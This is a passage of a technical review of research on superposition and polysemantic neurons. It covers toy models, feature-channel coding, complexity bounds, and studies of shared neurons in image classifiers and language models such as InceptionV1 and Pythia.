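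Their smallest example shows why interference adds little error when features are rare. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network has to store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both outputs are wrongly 0. The total expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ perfectly and always outputting 0 for f₂ gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If p is 1%, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

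This depends on the readers being nonlinear. The best linear reader of h explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are, because f₂ disturbs the reading of f₁ whenever it appears, even when f₁ is absent.

### The trade-off in Toy Models of Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks on a larger version of this task. Each input x is a list of n artificial features. A feature is 0 with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

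h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the final ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. Representing one more feature would reduce the error on that feature but add errors proportional to (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² on others, and in a linear network this never lowers the total loss.

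The ReLU changes this. When feature i is present alone with value 1, the error it causes on feature j is

Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

If the two directions point away from each other, Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative and, with no positive bias, there is no error. A small positive overlap also causes no error if a negative bias cancels it. When several features are active, they can still interfere in ways that the ReLU doesn't remove. But inputs with k active features make up a share of the data proportional to (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so these cases matter less as the features become sparser.

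The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features, and how it arranged them depended on how often they were active. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important ones, along perpendicular directions. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

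In a regular pentagon, each direction lies at 72 degrees to its two neighbours and at 144 degrees to the other two. Shi and colleagues give a bound showing that no five directions of equal length in a plane can have a smaller total squared overlap. About 87% of that total comes from the pairs at 144 degrees, but their interference is harmless because it is negative and the ReLU removes it. The bias offsets the rest, and the network lengthens its directions slightly to make up for the signal that the bias takes away.

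### From dedicated neurons to shared sets

The coordinates of h in this model, like those of the residual stream, are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with five neurons on ten features of decreasing importance. The arrangement depended on how often the features were active:

| How often each feature is active | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
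|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five | None |
| 20–50% | Three | Three, in two neurons |
| 15% | Two | Five, in three neurons |
| 12% | One | Six, in four neurons |
| 5–8% | None | Eight, in five neurons |
| 4% or less | None | Ten, each with its own pair of neurons |

The code for three features in two neurons is the same as the earlier one for cats, cars and boats. Up to scale, the features' weights to the two neurons are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the output weights are copies of these.

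In the code for six features in four neurons, one neuron separates the more important features from the less important ones. Each of the three more important features uses a different pair of the remaining three neurons, and each of the three less important features uses just one of them. The code for eight features extends this pattern, with each feature using either three out of four neurons or one out of four. In the sparsest networks, each of the ten features uses a different one of the ten possible pairs of five neurons, like the six concepts in the four-neuron example.

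Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and show the one with the lowest loss, so these codes are the tidiest results. They also acknowledge that the task is artificial, because the hidden ReLU doesn't help the network reconstruct its input. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes those biases positive so that the ReLU has no effect.

Their next task required the neurons to compute the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without sharing needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The researchers gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. When the features were active on at least 30% of inputs, each neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic.

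At intermediate levels, many neurons had a large weight from one feature and small weights from others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so a method like Network Dissection, which uses only the strongest activations, could easily misclassify the neuron as dedicated to that feature.

Elhage and colleagues traced how two neurons in one of these networks work together. In a simplified version, the first neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ from two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 to the corresponding outputs. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. If the first feature is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but an unwanted 4 to the second. The second neuron prevents this error by strongly inhibiting the second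 output in exactly that case, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into 0. The first neuron's activity is therefore evidence for the second feature only when the second neuron is inactive.

Which features share dimensions depends on their importance as well as their sparsity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used a simpler quadratic model to study how a loss function divides a network's limited dimensions among independent features. Shi and colleagues explain that, in this model, the most important features get a whole dimension each and the least important get none. Those in between can get a fraction of one, but only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For example, a feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be 1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing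 could help only if the feature were active on less than a third of inputs.

### Feature channels

Apart from the absolute-value task, these networks only had to store features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, examined how networks use shared neurons to compute logical formulas. They call the mechanism feature channel coding. For a layer that has to compute "x₃ AND x₆" from inputs that are each 0 or 1, it works like this:

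1. The new feature has a set of neurons, for example neurons 4 and 10.
2. Both inputs connect to every neuron in this set with a weight of 1.
3. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.
4. The next layer detects the feature by combining the neurons in the set.

Every neuron in the set computes the same function, so if no other feature used them, they would form a disjunctive code of the duplicating kind. A single neuron is unreliable because the sets overlap. Suppose "x₂ AND x₄" and "x₇ AND x₉" both use neuron 2. That neuron also turns on when x₂ and x₇ are both 1, even if neither feature is present. The other neurons in the two sets stay off, so a reader that responds only when most of a set is active will not respond. Larger sets make each accidental activation matter less.

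Adler and colleagues first designed this mechanism by hand and then looked for it in networks trained by gradient descent. One network, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, had to report whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were 1. The raw table of weights looked random, but when they put the two inputs of each pair side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. The set for a pair consists of the neurons to which both inputs have positive weights. The set for "x₃ AND x₁₁" was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and neuron 4 also belonged to the sets of three other pairs.

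The overlap between these sets helps the network distinguish true pairs from false ones. Inputs 3 and 11, a true pair, share six of these neurons, whereas inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, share only two. Neurons with a negative weight to the output widen the gap in output between true and false pairs. Neuron 3, for example, receives positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it turns on for this false pair and lowers the output. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel.

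This structure was regular enough for Adler and colleagues to recover the formulas from the first layer of weights alone. They ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this method nearly always found all the right pairs.

To measure how common the codes were, they trained networks with 32 inputs on formulas made of four-input clauses, such as "x₁ AND x₅ AND x₉ AND x₂₀". The output was true if any clause was true. For each clause, they counted the neurons that had positive weights from all four inputs and a positive weight to the output. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, about half had positive output weights. If the signs of the input weights were random, one in 16 of those neurons would have positive weights from all four of a given clause's inputs, or about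 two neurons per clause. Networks trained on four clauses had 14 per clause.

The excess shrank as the formulas grew. For formulas with 64 clauses, the pattern appeared about twice as often in the smaller networks as in random weights, and almost 1.7 times as often in networks with 128 neurons.

The codes also contained more detail than the output required. Another network learned to report whether a string of 128 bits contained four 1s in a row. On average, the code for each possible position used about 13 of the network's 128 hidden neurons, and two codes shared about two neurons. By checking which codes were fully active, Adler and colleagues could list the exact position of every run for 83% of inputs, although the network was trained only to answer yes or no.

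### When formulas outgrow the network

Networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons all started to make errors when the number of four-input clauses reached roughly the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to limited space for codes. With 32 inputs and 32 neurons, about 16 neurons have positive output weights, and about half of each one's 32 input weights are positive. The other half need to be negative, because a neuron with only positive weights couldn't distinguish four inputs from one clause from four inputs taken from different clauses. Each clause uses four positive weights in a neuron, so each neuron has room for about four clauses, and the 16 neurons have about 64 places in total. With 32 clauses, each clause can therefore be coded in about two neurons.

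Errors began when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per clause, and the networks didn't switch to another method. The close match between the two thresholds supports the explanation, but the estimate can't be a strict limit. With 64 clauses, it allows one neuron per clause, as random signs would. Clauses that share some inputs can also share positive weights. This matters more for short clauses, and networks trained on two-input clauses handled many more of them.

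These networks therefore shared neurons without gaining much capacity. Adler and colleagues say they didn't really achieve superposition with four-input clauses, because errors began at about the point where features outnumbered neurons.

### Different readers for the same neurons

A network with a single output also has only one reader for its hidden neurons, so it can't show different readers combining the same neurons in different ways. Adler and colleagues trained a few networks with more outputs. One had 32 neurons and two outputs, each for its own formula of eight clauses, and it got both outputs right on 97.3% of test inputs. Clauses of the same formula shared neurons, but the two outputs mostly used different ones. Each neuron that supported a clause had a large weight to one output and a much smaller weight to the other. Only the 12 neurons that counted against both outputs were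 clearly shared between them. A network with three outputs behaved in much the same way. With four outputs and as many clauses as neurons, error rates rose to around a third.

More recent experiments on a different task provide a better example of a divergent code. Shi and colleagues describe a series of studies in which a network with 50 hidden neurons must compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 sparse features. In the first, by Braun and colleagues (2025), the network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that, because of the task's design, each feature's target included small amounts of the other features. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

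Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used the clean version of the task and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it spread its errors much more evenly, because the fourth power penalises large errors far more heavily relative to small ones. A single error of 1 gives a loss of 1 under either measure, while ten errors of 0.3 give a total of 0.9 under squared error but only 0.081 under the fourth power.

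In the solution for the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Each of the 100 outputs reads its own combination of neurons. To test whether these sets of neurons mattered to the outputs, the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output changed to the second feature in every pair they tried. This is the strongest evidence so far of a divergent code in a trained network, although the outputs were too weak, at about 81% of the correct slope. Having too few neurons doesn't guarantee sharing, since the same network with an ordinary loss left half the features out.

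### Limits on computing with shared neurons

Computing new features takes more neurons than storing features does. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved this for networks that compute the ANDs of different pairs of inputs.

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose that one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of F such ANDs, depending only on its weights. The weights then have to specify which list it is, and there are so many possible lists that this takes at least about F log F bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of N neurons has a number of weights proportional to N². If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N² must be at least proportional to F log F, so N must be at least proportional to

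√(F log F)

For a million ANDs, this is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constant factors. Just representing which few of a million features are active takes on the order of log F neurons, or about 20, again ignoring constant factors.

They also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a number of neurons proportional to √F log F, or about 20,000 in the same example. These networks use feature channels for inputs that contribute to few of the ANDs, because an input that contributes to many would partly activate too many channels. Further layers average over each channel and round the result to 0 or 1 so that errors don't build up.

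The result assumes binary inputs, and the main construction allows only two of them to be active at once. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor proportional to v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of inputs. For ten active inputs, v2ᵛ alone is over 10,000. The lower bound applies to a design that must handle every list in the family, so a network built for one particular list may need far fewer neurons.

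*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives an example of such a saving. Its network computes the AND of every possible pair of inputs. This is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a choice among tasks. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and turns on if at least two of them are active. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs can also turn on some of these neurons, but rarely many of them if few inputs are active.

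Shi and colleagues give the number of neurons required for separately represented inputs as proportional to (log d)⁸, where d is the number of inputs. This term grows very slowly when d is very large, but it is already about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the result has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

The same work also complicates experiments. As Shi and colleagues explain, suitable one-layer networks with random weights already make every pairwise AND readable in this way, so a probe may find an AND in a trained layer that training did nothing to produce.

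### Sharing without a shortage of neurons

The 16-neuron network that checked eight pairs of inputs had two neurons for every pair, but it still shared neurons between pairs. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. As Shi and colleagues explain, the random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and some kinds of training keep them there. A penalty on total activity does this by encouraging each feature to concentrate on few neurons, and random noise during training can have the same effect.

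Such collisions should be common even with plenty of spare neurons. If each of d features settles at random on one of m neurons, the expected number of pairs that land on the same neuron is

d(d − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs. This is a simplification, since features that interfere badly could separate during training. Lecomte and colleagues showed how the mechanism works in idealised settings and also observed it in trained networks.

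Adler and colleagues offer a related hypothesis about their own network, which they don't prove. There are many more ways to compute a formula with overlapping sets than with separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to arrive at an overlapping solution and stay there. Haider and colleagues mention another possible cause in language models, which process text as pieces of words. The same piece can occur in words with different meanings, so activity in response to it may reflect several of those meanings.

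A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If the layer does, giving each feature its own neuron would force the network to drop some features. If the sharing is incidental, the network may lose little or nothing when the features are separated, and a wider layer would reduce the sharing but might not eliminate it. To tell which is the case, researchers need to know how many features the layer represents. They can count them in a toy network because they chose the features.

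### Beyond one hidden layer

Most of these networks have a single hidden layer, and their features are independent or follow a simple rule. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of dedicated and shared neurons to occur in larger models too, but they are much less sure about the particular geometric arrangements.

Reading codes from the signs of the weights also depends on knowing which inputs correspond to which features. Adler and colleagues tested this by scrambling the inputs with a fixed matrix before the first layer, much as a language model converts words into vectors. The trained weights then showed no visible pattern. Multiplying them by the scrambling matrix made the codes visible again.

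This works because nothing nonlinear happens between the scrambling and the first layer. In a deeper network, each later layer receives features that earlier neurons have computed and mixed, and that have passed through a bias and a ReLU. Adler and colleagues propose working forward one layer at a time, using the codes found in each layer to unscramble the inputs to the next, but they don't yet have a general method that works after the first layer.

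## Shared neurons in image and language models

Nobody chooses the features in advance when a network is trained on photographs or ordinary text. Researchers have to work out which concepts share neurons and then how later units tell those concepts apart, but most studies do only the first step.

A neuron can be shared even if all later units read it in the same way. Bricken and colleagues give a small example to explain why models they had trained to use very few neurons at a time still had polysemantic ones. Suppose a model has a single on-or-off neuron and has to predict the next word in four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each of which always leads to its own word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts that word perfectly but can't distinguish the other three contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model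 can always narrow the next word down to two, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The code isn't divergent, because the outputs for A's word and B's word respond to the neuron identically and nothing later in the model separates the two contexts.

### Cars, dogs and filters with several uses

The best-known example of sharing in an image network comes from InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one of its later middle layers that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable car detector, and the car neuron's weights spread its signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

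The network had a clean car detector and then mixed its signal with others. This is more informative than finding a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs, which might exist because the network never managed to separate the two. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. They offer this as an explanation and don't measure what later layers recover. To show a divergent code, they would need to follow the weights one layer further and find one unit that combines these neurons to detect dogs and another that combines them differently to detect cars.

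Following the weights is harder when neurons are polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how common sharing is in AlexNet, using the labelled images from Network Dissection. For each concept, they trained a weighted sum of all the filters (convolutional units) in a layer either to mark where the concept appears in an image or to decide whether the image contains it. They then compared the weighted sum with the best single filter.

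In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 76% of concepts when marking regions and for 88% when classifying whole images. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a combination can put all its weight on the best filter and so should do worse only if something goes wrong in training. Of the 133 concepts for which it did worse at classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. The number of filters that helped is more informative. In marking regions, performance peaked at about eight filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

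Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts shared each best filter. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the region task. But that layer has only 64 filters for 682 concepts, and the method gives every concept a best filter, however poor the match, so the average must be about 11 concepts per filter. In later layers, some shared filters also seem to detect a single broader concept. One filter that did well for sheep, horses and cows seems to detect the torso of a grazing animal.

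The weights in these combinations belong to the researchers' own classifiers, so they can't show how AlexNet itself uses its filters, but they do show that one concept can be read from the same layer in more than one way. The weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "cat" and "horse" when the task was to mark regions (cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73), and to those for "muzzle" and "paw" when it was to classify images (0.73 and 0.65). Two downstream units with different functions could plausibly differ in the same way, but confirming this would require finding such units inside the network.

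### Patterns that no single neuron shows

Examining neurons one at a time may miss a concept that is spread over several of them. For example, the known curve detector neurons in InceptionV1 leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested their latents on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps.

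The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two latents that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on the latents' activity, the third latent's strongest activations shrank and those of the other two grew. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the third latent was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also means that how a neuron splits depends on the training settings.

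Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples instead of a systematic survey. Gorton doesn't test whether later layers use the new curve latents. Circle detectors would be a good place to check this, because a circle contains curves of every orientation. If the detectors' weights aligned with the new latents as well as with the known neurons, that would be evidence that the network reads these orientations from combinations of neurons.

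Latents may also look more meaningful than neurons only because the researchers who trained the autoencoder expect them to. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this by recruiting 481 outside judges for three online experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned pattern of neurons and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

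To find a pattern to compare with each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the whole layer's activations on those images as sums of ten non-negative patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. If the neuron responded to several things, this pattern should represent one of the most common.

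In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly by noticing that one group contained, for example, no monkeys, without recognising what the images had in common. The other two experiments reduced this problem by matching the kinds of object in the two groups.

| Network | Objects matched | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
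| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. People found the patterns easier to recognise than the neurons, as one would expect if neurons mix several concepts. But people still performed far above chance on the neurons, so many neurons must have had something recognisable in common across their top images. The experiments used only strongly activating images, which tend to make a neuron look more specific to one concept than it is.

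Colin and colleagues also tested whether the patterns affect the networks' outputs. In ResNet50, small changes to a pattern affected the score of the relevant class about as much as small changes to the matching neuron did, and in VGG16 they affected it slightly more. This is evidence that the networks use the patterns, but a class score combines the effects of everything between the pattern and the output, so it doesn't show which downstream units respond to the pattern or how.

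Colin and colleagues then scored how concentrated each pattern was, from 0 for a pattern spread evenly over the layer to 1 for a pattern confined to one neuron. ResNet50's patterns averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45. In a layer of 256 neurons, a pattern spread evenly over 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. They interpret the difference as more superposition in ResNet50. That interpretation seems too strong, because they fitted only ten patterns at a time, far fewer than a layer has neurons. A pattern may also include neurons for whatever usually appears alongside its main subject.

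### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Researchers can also separate a polysemantic neuron's meanings by looking at what activates it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for neurons in the last hidden layer of several ResNet image classifiers. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron k and estimated how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed in each image:

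Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative measures how sensitive neuron k is to that activation. Images with similar lists of contributions presumably activate neuron k through the same upstream circuit. Dreyer and colleagues grouped the images by their contributions, using a standard clustering method, and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron. For example, one ResNet50 neuron split into a lipstick neuron and a wild boar neuron.

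They used CLIP, the image and text model, to measure how similar the relevant parts of the images were within each group. The groups were more visually consistent than groups based on the layer's overall activations. That makes sense because the overall activations reflect everything in an image, such as a boat in the background, while the contributions reflect only what drives the neuron.

This is good evidence that the neuron has separate causes, but it doesn't show that later layers respond differently to each cause. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(u + v), where u is the evidence for lipstick and v is the evidence for a boar. If lipstick alone and a boar alone each give 1, the next layer receives the same number in both cases, and that number doesn't indicate which circuit produced it. A downstream unit can distinguish the two only by combining this neuron's output with that of other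 neurons, and the method doesn't examine those combinations.

A neuron can have separate upstream circuits for a single concept. The method would probably split InceptionV1's dog-head neuron into left-facing and right-facing parts, although later units may treat the two the same way. The clustering step also produces as many groups as researchers specify, even when a neuron has only one meaning, so they have to check how distinct the groups are.

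A divergent code would be unusually easy to test for because this neuron is in the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the class outputs. The networks were trained on ImageNet, which has classes for both lipstick and wild boar. If both outputs have a large positive weight on this neuron, they must rely on different additional neurons to tell the two classes apart. Both sets of weights are available in the trained network.

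### The French neuron and the words "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to find both dedicated and shared neurons in language models. They trained probes on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to detect more than 100 properties of text, and limited each probe to at most k neurons. An ordinary probe can succeed by combining weak evidence from an entire layer, so its success doesn't show much about which neurons encode a concept. If a probe succeeds with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the concept. If it fails with k = 1 but succeeds with k = 3, the concept may be spread over a few neurons.

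Finding the best k neurons is difficult because even a layer of the smallest model, with 2,048 neurons, has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. For small k, they then used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set among these. For larger k, they repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

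With k = 1, they found a neuron that fires almost only on French text. The probe averaged activations over whole passages, which can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also checked the neuron's activation on individual tokens (words and pieces of words). In the smallest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed the loss on other languages. The model therefore uses the neuron, which makes it one of the better candidates for a single-neuron code. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so most of that model's ability in French must depend on other neurons.

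Even the French neuron isn't perfectly selective. It also fires on French names in English text, and Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't rule out other, very rare triggers.

Two-word phrases gave a very different result. For each of 21 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", the researchers looked for neurons that responded to the phrase but not to either word when paired with a different one. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those examples would have thought it was a German neuron.

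Gurnee and colleagues then took three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, because the other phrases rarely activated all three. For example, if "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 1 and another phrase gives one of them an activation of 2, the total is 3 for "social security" and 2 for the other phrase.

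Phrases are particularly well suited to sharing neurons, as rare features were in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given position in a text, so the shared neurons never have to represent two at once.

This is strong evidence of sharing, but the researchers computed the sum themselves and didn't look for a downstream neuron that does the same, though one could. Their other evidence comes from the neurons' input weights and biases. A neuron that fires only for particular combinations of words needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that one word alone isn't enough to activate it. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers fit this description much better than later ones. That supports the idea that early layers use shared neurons to recognise phrases, but it doesn't show how later units read the results.

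On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but they didn't simply replace shared neurons with dedicated ones. The drop was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons changed little with model size for parts of speech and two-word phrases.

### Output words as downstream readers

In a model with many layers, a neuron may affect thousands of later units, and finding the relevant ones is difficult. The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied has only one layer. Its 512 neurons act mainly on the model's outputs, one for each token it can predict, with only a normalisation step in between. Researchers can calculate exactly how much weight each neuron has in each output.

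One of the 4,096 latents in the autoencoder they examined most closely is active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No individual neuron resembles this latent. Its direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative, so the model partly represents Arabic by making some neurons less active.

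These numbers imply that latents share many neurons. The dictionary has about 3,600 latents, excluding those that were never or almost never active. If each had large coefficients on 27 neurons, the average neuron would contribute to about 190 latents.

When active, the Arabic latent also raises the probability of Arabic characters, and subtracting it from the neurons' activations makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on activations, so these effects on outputs are independent evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses. They also found a very similar latent in a second model trained from a different random start. But when they shuffled the original model's weights, most of the latents that responded to more than a single token made little sense.

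Neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of languages other than English, is the neuron whose activations best match the Arabic latent, and it is also the best match for a Hebrew latent. Yet each latent raises the probability of characters in its own script, so the outputs for the two scripts must combine the layer's neurons differently. Since these outputs are part of the model, this comes closer to a divergent code than any probe does.

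This still isn't conclusive. The best match may be a poor one, and the correlation between neuron 489 and the Hebrew latent is only about 0.1. A neuron can also correlate with a latent without contributing much to the latent's direction. The interventions changed whole latents, and so changed many neurons at once in fixed proportions. A stronger test would be to ablate a single neuron with a large coefficient in both directions and check whether predictions of both scripts get worse. The researchers could then use the output weights to find which other neurons the two sets of outputs rely on.

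Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserves 79% of the layer's improvement to predictions. The remaining 21% depends on something the latents miss, which could include details of how the outputs combine shared neurons.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) examines how a single neuron can have several effects. Its method, ROTATE, scores every token in a language model's vocabulary against the neuron's weights. If the neuron strongly promotes one coherent concept, a few tokens get extreme scores and most score near zero, so the distribution has high kurtosis. ROTATE rotates the neuron's weight vector to find directions with high kurtosis, and so divides the vector into "vocabulary channels" that each correspond to a distinct concept. It does this from the weights alone, without running the model.

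Vocabulary channels are evidence that one neuron's weights can contain several concepts. But an active neuron adds its whole output direction to the residual stream, so those concepts always appear in the same proportions. For only one of them to influence the answer, other neurons must cancel the rest, or later units must not respond to them. Comparing weights with the vocabulary also leaves out the layers in between, which contain most of the units that read the neuron's output. So the method can suggest which neurons to test for a divergent code, but testing them requires tracing their effects on particular downstream units.

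### Do different units read one concept from different neurons?

A divergent code can mean that downstream units read different concepts from shared neurons, or that they read the same concept from different subsets of neurons. Testing for the second variant requires measuring several downstream units separately, which few studies of language models do.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, makes verbs agree with singular and plural nouns. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention modules and MLPs, then compared pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". In each pair, they set a latent in one sentence to its value in the other, and measured how far a later latent moved towards its own value in the other sentence. For example,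 when they set an early plural-noun latent in plural sentences to its value in the singular ones, a later latent that promotes plural verbs moved, on average, 75% of the way to its value in the singular sentences.

The model represents plural nouns in much the same way in every type of sentence, but information about the noun's number can reach the verb by several routes. In "The man that the dog…", the next verb has to agree with "dog", so the information is already in the right position and attention doesn't need to move it. In "The dogs in the park…", attention has to carry it from "dogs" to the end of the phrase, either directly or through the word just after "dogs". The route through that word leads to a plural-verb latent that the model uses only when other words separate the subject from the verb.

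These routes can conflict. In "The lawyers that the minister…", the next verb should agree with the singular "minister", but the model copies the plural signal from "lawyers" onto every word of the clause, which pushes it towards a plural verb. Removing the plural-verb latent from the last word substantially reduced this effect. The routes therefore affect behaviour differently, which is the kind of evidence one would look for to show that one concept has several readers.

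The study also shows why a latent's effect on a verb isn't enough to identify a reader. When the researchers forced another latent to a high value on the last word, it strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal sentences, however, its value depended on the noun nearest the verb, and the model didn't use it to make the verb agree with a more distant subject.

But the direct route and the route through the extra word don't have to read different neurons. They could both respond to exactly the same plural signal and differ only in where they send it. The autoencoders also took MLP outputs as input, and these mix the activations of the hidden neurons, so the inputs had no axes for individual neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features unnecessarily, since two of the plural-noun latents had almost identical effects on all later parts of the model. They traced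 these routes only in Pythia-70M. In the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for grammatical number in the word embeddings and found one dominant plural latent in each model.

None of these studies shows different units reading one concept through different subsets of neurons. Researchers could test for this by adapting the experiment on grammatical number, ablating neurons in an early MLP one at a time instead of swapping latents, and measuring the effect on each route separately. If removing one neuron weakened the plural signal on the direct route but not on the other, and removing a second neuron did the reverse, the two routes would be reading the same concept from different neurons.

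## Does sharing make neurons the wrong unit of analysis?

Many researchers have concluded from polysemantic neurons that individual neurons are the wrong thing to study. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical version of the argument, which goes like this:

1. Language models represent more features than they have neurons.
2. Features therefore have to share neurons.
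3. A neuron that several features share has no stable meaning.
4. Researchers should therefore analyse models using other units, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

The evidence for the first three claims is mixed, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are all true.

### Counting features

Nobody knows how many features a language model represents. A large SAE dictionary doesn't show this number because, as Shi and colleagues point out, researchers choose the dictionary's width themselves.

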